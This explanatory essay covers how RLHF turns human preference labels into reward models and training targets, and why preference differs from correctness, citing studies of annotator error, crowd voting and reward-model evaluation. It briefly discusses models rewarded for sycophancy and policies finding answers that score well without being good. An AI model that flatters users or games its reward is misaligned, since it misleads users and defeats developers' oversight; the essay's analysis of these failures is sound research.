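# Human preferences as training targets, and how they differ from correctness

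## How does a human preference become a training target?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to give answers that people prefer. The model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which makes it fluent but doesn't train it to do what a user asks. RLHF is a later stage of training. People read several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict their picks. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the separate model predicts people will pick. This favors correct answers only to the extent that the people comparing answers tend to pick correct ones.

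### Why compare answers at all

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it needs a number for how good each attempt was. In an Atari game, the score is that number. For most things people want done, nobody can write down how to calculate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A designer can write a formula over the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but the robot may then maximise the formula without doing what the designer intended. Demonstrating the task also fails when the robot's body is too unlike a human one. A person can still recognise a good attempt, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on that. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. After about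 an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement for which they saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. In some domains, people also found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score, and the system learned just as much from the comparisons.

A similar problem arose with text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained translation and summarisation systems to maximise word overlap with a reference text, and got systems that scored well but wrote broken sentences. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. For example, people can readily judge whether a letter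 of apology strikes the right tone but would struggle to write a rule for it, whereas a sum can be checked by rule.

The method greatly improved chat models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

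### From one choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chat model how long to boil an egg. The policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, writes two answers. Answer A gives one time for a soft yolk and another for a hard one. Answer B gives a single time and a paragraph on the history of the egg cup. An annotator (a person who compares or rates model answers) reads both and picks A. The preference label records that the annotator chose A over B for this prompt, but not why. In many datasets, it also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues let annotators mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

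One label provides little information, so the method needs tens of thousands. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate. They then ranked the policy's own answers to a larger set of prompts, four to nine at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect labels because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

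The labels train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

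Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, it gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For each label, the reward model's training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 1 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer 1 below, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Over many labels, the reward model learns the scores that best predict the annotators' choices.

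The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that an annotator picks one over the other. The formula doesn't refer to truth or quality. It also implies that annotators almost never pick the lower-reward answer when the gap is wide, but real annotators get tired or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given response was random.

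Bai and colleagues tested these predictions by sorting pairs of answers by score gap and checking how often annotators had chosen the higher-scored answer. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels, the rates matched the formula very well. For one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, annotators chose the higher-scored answer slightly more often than predicted. A well-calibrated model can still get many individual choices wrong. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training labels 72% of the time, and those of new annotators 70% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

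### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because people can't grade answers fast enough. InstructGPT's training ran through 256,000 graded attempts, more than a team of 40 could have read as it went along. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it immediately, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

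The reward model learned its scores from a particular range of answers and may not score very different text sensibly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the quantity to maximise as the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence. A larger β, the optimisation strength, shrinks the penalty, so training pushes harder towards high reward.

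This objective has an exact solution. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer y would be

new probability(y) = original probability(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Training, in this ideal form, invents no answers. It takes the answers the policy could already give and reweights them by their reward.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the egg question. The starting policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, and the reward model scores A higher by 1. With β at 1, A's weight is multiplied by e, about 2.7, and its share rises to 40%. With β at 3 the share is 83%, and with β at 5 it is 97%. At all three settings, the reward model still predicts that annotators would choose B 27% of the time. The policy's final split therefore depends on β as well as on what annotators prefer, and a large β can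 turn a mild majority preference into a near-certain answer.

The letter β is easy to misread in the original papers. Ouyang and colleagues, like many others, use it for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the optimisation strength, so a larger β in their notation means weaker optimisation. Their value of 0.02 corresponds to a strength of 50. At that strength, the formula would multiply the odds between two answers by e⁵⁰ for every point of difference in their rewards, leaving almost only the top-scored answers. Real training takes a limited number of steps and may end far from that point, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to where a given run stops.

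Best-of-N pushes towards high reward without training the policy. The policy draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues used this to produce some of the answers that their annotators compared, most often with N at 16. A larger N means a stronger push, just as a larger β does. With N at 16, there is about an 81% chance that the selected answer is one the reward model would rank in the top tenth of the policy's normal output. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N is also a reweighting. Ignoring ties, it multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. At N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, while an answer of middling rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size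 of an answer's lead makes no difference, whereas the exponential formula rewards a larger lead.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does not need a separate reward model. It solves the reweighting formula for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy can be trained directly on the same preference labels. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the starting policy stays in the loss as a reference point, which still discourages the trained policy from moving too far from it.

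### What annotators are asked

The method above would work equally well on any kind of choice, because its input is which answer the annotator chose. The instructions to annotators determine what counts as the better answer.

In the robotics experiments, contractors answered a question close to "which do you prefer?". They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. For a backflip, this leaves little doubt about what counts as better.

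Comparing chat answers leaves a great deal to the annotator's judgment. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, asked annotators to choose the "more helpful and honest" answer and mostly let them decide what the words meant, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that annotators often preferred answers with broken web links, which are about the easiest falsehood to catch. They suspected that techniques other than pure human feedback would be better at making models honest. In a parallel task with nearly the same interface, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* answer. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, so two datasets that look similar can encode conflicting targets.

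Ouyang and colleagues ranked their priorities differently for training and evaluation. When annotators produced the training labels, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When they judged the finished models, they were told: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." An exception let a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The team explained that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have forced difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. The result is still odd, because the reward model learned from labels made under one ranking and the policy trained to maximise its scores was judged under another. InstructGPT was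 more truthful than GPT-3 on most measures, so labels that put helpfulness first evidently carry some information about truth, even though they do not make truth the target.

The annotator is also usually not the person the answer is for. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. They had to infer from the text alone what the customer wanted, so their labels record guesses about what would help.

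### Where a program can check the answer

Some tasks can be scored without asking people what they prefer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether a piece of code runs properly. For such tasks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks each answer against a standard fixed in advance. An answer that fails the check earns no reward, however much annotators would have liked it. Developers often drop the KL penalty in RLVR and maximise the reward alone. They tend to keep the penalty for subjective tasks, where a policy can more easily find answers that score well without being good. Verifiers have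 blind spots too, but confident prose does not raise an answer's score on a test suite, as it can with human annotators.

Current systems train on both human preferences and verifiable correctness. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes one example, a small model that answers questions about text and images. The developers sorted prompts by whether an answer can be checked. They had another language model verify each checkable prompt four times and kept only those on which all four passes agreed. They then trained the model on these prompts for 600 rounds. Rewards came from geometric measurements for tasks such as locating an object in a picture, and from a language model that verified answers to more general questions. Next, the developers ran 300 rounds of RLHF on open-ended prompts, after filtering out any with a definite right answer.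 A preference model scored each answer by comparing it with one from a stronger model. A further 500 rounds, on combining several lines of reasoning, again used verifiable rewards.

Even the preference stage included some checks. An answer with a fabricated reference or link received a reward of zero, however well it otherwise compared with other answers, and answers lost points for unjustified certainty. Other developers replace the general question of which answer is better with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. Gehrmann describes reward models that score with rubrics as a popular approach, though someone still has to choose the criteria.

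## How does preferring an answer differ from judging it correct?

Someone who judges an answer correct can be wrong. An annotator who accepts "17 × 24 = 418" has made a mistake, even if a thousand colleagues agree with her, because the product is 408. Whether an answer is correct depends on a standard that is independent of the person judging it. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards for AI systems, gives the usual philosophical formula for the simplest such standard, which doesn't refer to a speaker or an audience: the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

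A preference is a person's ranking of options. If one reader prefers a poem's gloomy ending and another prefers a cheerful alternative, neither is wrong. A preference can rest on a mistake, as when someone picks a restaurant that closed last year, but the mistake is her belief that it is open, not her liking for it.

Correctness also doesn't cover everything people care about in an answer. *Truthful AI* points out that a system that states nothing is trivially truthful. Two explanations of long multiplication can both be correct when only one helps a ten-year-old, so a developer needs information beyond correctness to tell which is better.

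In practice, annotators often do something between preferring an answer and judging it correct. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preference labels are typically "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. An annotator who decides which answer follows the instructions better is applying a criterion, which she can misapply, rather than reporting which answer she would like to receive. In one of their hypothetical cases, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, but the same users might not think it best once they weighed the legal and moral issues. Asking what users would enjoy and asking what they think best can therefore produce opposite labels, and the format of a label doesn't show which question the annotator had in mind.

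### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro proposes that the pious is whatever the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In the first case, the gods are recognising something that was already there and could in principle fail to recognise it, whereas in the second they can't be wrong, because their love makes it pious. Similarly, we can ask whether annotators prefer a chat model's answer because it is good, or whether it is good because they prefer it.

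Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, considers how developers should choose annotators and treat their labels. If annotators prefer an answer because it is good, their labels are *evidence* of its quality, so developers should hire people who know the subject and may set a label aside when they have better evidence. If an answer is good because annotators prefer it, the annotators have *authority*, rather like a small legislature. They should then be a random or representative sample of the public, and a developer who removes them for disagreeing with her defeats the purpose of consulting them.

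Coyne adds a role with no counterpart in the dialogue. Annotators may *extend* the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. He puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements. He thinks labels are treated as evidence by Bai and colleagues, who left more to their annotators and hoped for some wisdom of the crowd.

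The difference matters most when annotators disagree. Suppose 60 out of 100 call an answer offensive. If offensiveness were a fact that people detect more or less well, the other 40 would probably be mistaken, and a developer could reasonably record the answer as offensive. If it depends on what a community finds offensive, the 60% is what the developer set out to measure, and recording only "offensive" discards it. If the annotators have the authority to decide what the model should do, a vote may settle that, but the 40 in the minority weren't wrong about anything.

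Instructions to annotators seldom make clear whose standard to apply. Coyne gives the example of an instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves an annotator unsure whether to follow company policy, her own understanding of those words or the community's. He suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

### Four kinds of task

Neither answer to Socrates's question fits every prompt. A label can be evidence of different things, depending on whether the prompt has a right answer and how hard that answer is to find.

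Arithmetic is easy to check. Once someone has used a calculator to find 17 × 24, an annotator's label adds no evidence about whether the answer is 408 or 418. If she chose 418, her label is evidence about what influenced her, perhaps tiredness or the wrong answer's neater layout. When both answers are correct, though, her choice can still show which one set out the working more clearly.

A medical claim, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, also has a true answer, but finding it may take a pharmacist's time or a clinical trial. An annotator's label is evidence about that answer, and its strength depends on how reliable the annotator is. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and both are equally likely before anyone labels them. A label from someone who is right 60% of the time makes the chosen answer 60% likely to be correct. A second, independent label for the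 same answer from an equally reliable person raises this to 69%. A label from someone who is right half the time carries no information, and one from someone who is right 40% of the time is evidence for the answer they rejected. Coyne treats labels on medication dosage as evidence, partly because developers know no more about dosage than annotators do, but this is a better reason to hire pharmacists than to trust whichever annotators are available.

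Advice rests on reasons, but there is often no single right answer. Suppose a woman with two children and no savings asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. An answer that ignores the children is worse than one that considers them, and an answer that misstates her notice period contains a factual error. Two careful answers may still differ because one gives more weight to security and the other to ambition. An annotator's label is then evidence of which considerations mattered more to that annotator. If nearly everyone rejects an answer, it has probably missed something important, whereas an even split may only mean that annotators have different values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some options are hard to compare, and that a good assistant would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. A reward model can't represent two answers as hard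 to compare, because it gives each a single number, so either one ranks higher or they tie.

Some preferences are matters of taste, such as whether a poem should sound gloomy or cheerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that judgements of taste may express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. An annotator's label is good evidence of what that annotator likes and weaker evidence of what other people like. But there is a fact about whether the person who asked for the poem would like the gloomy version. If the aim is to please that person, even a label about taste is partly a guess at this fact, and the guess can be wrong.

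Machine learning researchers usually use a coarser division. Mittal and colleagues contrast verifiable tasks with non-verifiable ones, where the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The medical claim fits neither category well, because it isn't subjective but no quick program can check it. The same is true of many questions in law and history. With questions of this kind, a label is most easily mistaken for a check on correctness.

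Most real prompts mix these kinds. In the question about boiling an egg, how long a soft yolk takes is a matter of fact, whether to have it soft or hard is a matter of taste, and whether to mention the history of the egg cup depends on what would help. A single label covers all three. Coyne recommends that developers collect a separate label for each quality, from annotators suited to judge it, and he cites experiments in which separate labels did better than overall ones. He concedes that someone must still decide how much each quality counts.

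One of his own examples shows how easy it is to confuse whether a model should answer a question with what the correct answer is. He gives the public authority over whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, although he accepts that there is a fact about who won. Even if the public has that authority, it doesn't extend to deciding which answer is correct.

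### What a label leaves out

Suppose someone with a cold tells a chat model that she plans to take leftover antibiotics to get better faster, and asks if that is sensible. Answer A warmly agrees. Answer B explains that antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. Ann, an annotator, wants to pick the true answer, but she believes that antibiotics cure colds, so she picks A. Ben, another annotator, knows that they don't, but he likes answers that take the user's side, so he also picks A, which produces the same label as Ann's choice.

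The general argument runs as follows:

1. An annotator's choice depends on what she wants from an answer and on what she believes about the answers in front of her.
2. The preference label records the choice, and neither the want nor the belief.
3. Different combinations of wants and beliefs can lead to the same choice.
4. So the label alone can't show which combination produced it. An annotator who wants the truth and is mistaken about it leaves the same label as one who wants flattery.

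There is some direct evidence from RLHF that beliefs affect choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study of annotators' beliefs about how capable the system in training is. Those beliefs significantly affected which behaviour people preferred, and simple interventions could change the beliefs. Ann's belief is about medicine instead, but it affects the choice in the same way. Someone who thinks a robot can drive safely along a cliff edge may prefer the short route, while someone who wants the same thing but expects the robot to fall prefers the long one.

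Labels commonly record only the choice, though developers could ask for more information. Labels are hardest to interpret when the false answer is also the more pleasing one. If Ann or Ben had chosen B, the label would have been more informative, because someone who wants flattery has little reason to pick the answer that contradicts the user.

The reward model inherits the ambiguity. If 70% of annotators choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward above B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether those annotators are all like Ann, all like Ben or a mixture. The formula allows only for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the model of choice behind it, called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose the better option most of the time and lapse at random. A mistake that most annotators share isn't random, so the formula treats it as evidence that the false answer is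 better.

### Why more choices don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that labels alone cannot show whether Ann is mistaken or wants flattery, no matter what behaviour an observer sees or how much of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function, R, gives the value to her of each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and wants to recover R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he already knows what she would do in every situation. Even so, *any* reward function is compatible with what he knows, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

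Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found three absurd explanations among the simplest. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In the second, she wants at each moment exactly the action she takes. In the third, she wants to avoid exactly the actions she takes, and always picks the worst option. Each adds only a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must also specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

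Even if the observer finds the realistic pair, it has a rival. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and so a person who wants the exact opposite, and is wrong about how to get it every time, behaves identically. The rival's program is hardly longer than the original, so simplicity can't rule it out.

The claim that realistic explanations are more complex rests on a qualitative argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The reversed rival doesn't depend on that claim, only on a programming language in which a minus sign takes little code to write.

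Preference labels alone don't establish what an annotator wants. If she picks the agreeable answer a thousand times, she may want agreement, or she may want the truth and keep mistaking agreement for it. The labels are also consistent with her wanting people to contradict her and choosing wrongly every time, though nobody would take that explanation seriously.

### What would tell a want from an error

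People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The practical question is which assumptions would help in interpreting labels.

If we assume that annotators are rational apart from random slips, we must conclude, wrongly, that Ann values bad medical advice. Assuming that people want the truth works better in her case. Nearly everyone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the true answer, so a label favoring a false one can count as an error. The assumption is much less safe when someone asks what a model thinks of her poem or business plan, because she could quite plausibly want either an honest opinion or praise.

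A developer could also ask annotators to pick the correct answer from pairs she has already checked, measure how often they err, and allow for the same error rate elsewhere. Shah and others proposed in 2019 that a system learn people's biases alongside their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the system will learn the biases accurately without some limit on what errors people can make. Using a measured error rate raises a similar problem, because it helps only if people are about as good at catching false medical claims as they are at catching false sums, which is doubtful.

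A better test is to change what the annotator believes and see whether her choice changes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand of four tens can beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice could see that Bob's hand was weaker, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

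The same test would work on Ann and Ben. A researcher could show them both a reliable source on antibiotics and ask them to choose again. Ann would switch to B, and Ben would stay with A. The impossibility proof still applies, because its observer already knows what everyone would do after reading the source. The test has to assume that people who know the facts act on what they want, and that reading the source didn't change what they want, but these are modest assumptions. An annotator might also stay with A because she distrusts the source, so the researcher would need to check what she believed after reading it.

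A cheaper method is to ask annotators both which answer is correct and which they would rather receive, then compare the two labels. This relies on annotators being honest and knowing their own preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

A developer who only wants correct answers doesn't need to know whether people preferred an answer because of what they wanted or because they were mistaken. If she can check the claim about antibiotics, she knows that A is false, whatever Ann and Ben wanted. But a developer who wants to satisfy people's informed preferences, meaning what they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through, needs to know that Ann would change her mind and Ben would not.

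### Can a crowd outvote the errors?

Where a right answer exists, one way to deal with mistaken annotators is to ask more of them. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when this works. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each annotator picks it with the same probability p, and that their votes are independent. With 101 annotators, the probability that the majority is right is

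Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time, although each annotator is right only 60% of the time. If p is 0.45, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Adding people strengthens whichever tendency is there: with 1,001 annotators at 0.45, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time.

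The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. On a question of taste, a majority vote shows only what most voters like.

It also depends heavily on independence, an assumption that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe as "notoriously violated". Annotators who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and surroundings among these common causes. Annotators who compare two answers have read the same fluent paragraph and the same instructions, and many have picked up the same popular misconceptions.

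Suppose that three-quarters of questions are straightforward, and each annotator gets them right 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, like the one about antibiotics, and each annotator gets them right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%. But a majority of 101 annotators is now right on almost all the straightforward questions and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. A million annotators would do no better. This agrees with a revised theorem proved by Dietrich and Spiekermann, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

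The split among annotators doesn't show which questions are misleading. About 70% choose the right answer on a straightforward question and about 70% choose the wrong answer on a misleading one, so the level of agreement and the reward gap of 0.85 are the same in both cases. A reward model trained on labels from many people across many prompts can average out mistakes that vary from person to person, but it will learn the ones they share. Experiments are needed to find out how often annotators are misled this way.

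A more varied group of annotators would help if their errors had different causes. Hiring more people to read the same two answers gives the developer more opinions based on the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this kind of shared evidence with doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. In the antibiotics case, a single annotator who looks up a clinical trial could add more evidence than a hundred who don't.

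## Do people prefer the answers that are correct or that help them?

People tend to prefer correct answers when they can tell which answers are correct. How often they can tell varies widely with the question, the reader and the time available. To measure this, a researcher needs both a preference label and a check on correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, for the same pair of answers. Many studies have only one of these, or have them for different questions. Usefulness is harder to measure because someone has to observe what people manage to do after reading the answer.

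### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, come close to testing this question directly. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared 517 of its answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained no error of fact, concept, code or terminology. By this strict standard, 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

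Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on a random eight of these questions. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, so they spent roughly four minutes on each pair, including rating both answers. They could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. These are good conditions for catching errors, whereas Bai and colleagues didn't expect their annotators to do much fact-checking.

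The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They also rated the human answers as more correct, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, so overall they favoured the more reliable source. But they accepted 39% of the wrong answers as right, and when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

The 77% figure is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT got five of the eight questions wrong. Someone who ignored correctness when choosing among its answers would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. The difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance, because the 77% comes from only about 20 choices. Still, if the participants had been good at spotting ChatGPT's errors, the answers they preferred should have been wrong less often than its answers in general, and there is no sign of that.

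Most participants seem to have wanted the truth. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main factor in their preferences, so they were more like Ann, who wanted the true answer about antibiotics but was mistaken about it, than like Ben, who wanted agreement. Asked why they had missed an error, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between missing errors and familiarity with the topic, but they had only twelve participants and could easily have missed a real link.

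The type of error probably mattered too. Only 2% of the code errors in the larger set of answers were syntax errors, which a computer flags as soon as someone runs the program. Nearly half were logic errors, where the code may run but do the wrong thing. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking required running the code or reading long documentation, even though they were allowed to do both.

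GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from its 52% error rate. The false positive rate may apply better to them, since it depends on the readers as well as the model. It could also have risen, if newer models' mistakes are harder to notice.

### Researchers voting on questions in their own field

Expert annotators should do better, and *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. It introduces a website where researchers ask a question about the scientific literature, read answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the one they prefer. The first 102 annotators had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. By January 2026 the site hosted 47 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and had collected over 20,000 votes.

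No program can mark answers to most of these questions as right or wrong. One researcher, for example, asked what new trends are emerging in digital philology. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared votes with the opinions of other experts. On 400 pairs of answers, a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When experts voted again on pairs they had seen at least two weeks earlier, they agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time. Careless voting would have lowered both figures, so much of the gap between them probably reflects real differences of opinion between experts.

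Three of the researchers behind the site separately checked votes from the wider research community. They reviewed 50 votes each and set aside 17 in total on topics they didn't know well enough. Of the remaining 133, they judged 73.7% to be clearly reasonable and 17.3% to be acceptable, though someone could have justified a different vote. They judged the other 12 votes (9.0%) to be wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong votes could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%.

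The 91% figure is based on expert opinion, not on an independent check of the claims in each answer, so it does not measure accuracy. A vote counted as "wrong" if most reviewers would be likely to disagree with it. If a confident but false summary of a paper convinced both the voter and the reviewer, the vote counted as reasonable. The reviewers had also built the site, which gave them a stake in the result.

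Some evidence suggests that these annotators judged more than the surface features of answers. They tended to favour answers whose citations supported the claims and to mark down answers whose citations didn't, although this finding relies on classifications by OpenAI's o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues also read 100 cases where annotators had rejected both answers or had preferred another model's answer to one from a top-three model. One common fault in the losing answers was a claim that conflicted with the paper it cited, which a reader would struggle to notice without knowing the paper.

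### Is correctness what everyday voters reward?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone, whether or not they know the subject, can send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from the site and 80 from a smaller test set, MT-Bench. They scored the answers on twelve attributes, such as correctness, conciseness and grammar, trained a statistical model to predict the votes from these scores, and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

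Correctness was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred, along with completeness and plausibility, so even the general public seems to reward correct answers to mathematical questions. But plausibility, which Li and colleagues defined as whether an explanation sounds right regardless of truth, often mattered about as much. When GPT-4o scored the answers, plausibility was the best predictor and correctness the second best on both sets of questions. When the researchers scored a sample of the Chatbot Arena answers themselves, completeness and plausibility both predicted preferences better than correctness did.

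These rankings are rough. Most of the scores came from language models, which may mistake a plausible argument for a correct one, and the answers came from models of the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generation. The method can also show only that correctness helps an answer win votes, not how often the correct answer wins.

An annotator may fail to reward correctness because she misses an error, or because she notices it but cares more about something else. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a judge perceives in two answers from how much weight the judge gives it. In a small study, seven people compared 23 pairs of answers, chosen mainly because language models had disagreed about them. The people mostly saw the same qualities but disagreed about which ones mattered. They agreed with each other 92% of the time about individual attributes but only 62% of the time about which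 answer was better overall.

Correctness may be an exception, judging by a much larger study of language models in the same work. When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed on individual attributes 86% of the time on average. Agreement was about 92% for harmfulness, but only 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for whether the final answer was correct. If people are similar, disagreements about tone or detail may mostly reflect different priorities, while many disagreements about correctness may arise because one side misses an error.

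### Predicting votes and recognising right answers

A developer could choose the reward model that best predicts people's votes or the one that best recognises correct answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) that scores reward models on both abilities, to find out which leads to a better chat model. For preference, they used 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena. For correctness, they took 2,555 prompts from standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, generated 32 answers to each, and marked every answer with the test's own verifier. Each reward model then had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one.

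The strongest reward model tested matched people's votes on 67% of pairs and chose the correct answer on 69%. It chose correctly far more often in mathematics (79%) than on difficult science questions (59%), where guessing would give 50%.

Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on human preference was a better predictor of how well its chat model did than its correctness scores were. One of the nine, InternLM2-7B-Reward, chose the correct program only 44% of the time, worse than chance, yet the chat model trained with it came third. The larger InternLM2-20B-Reward chose the correct program 58% of the time and scored about the same as the 7B model on the other four tests,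 but its chat model tied for seventh.

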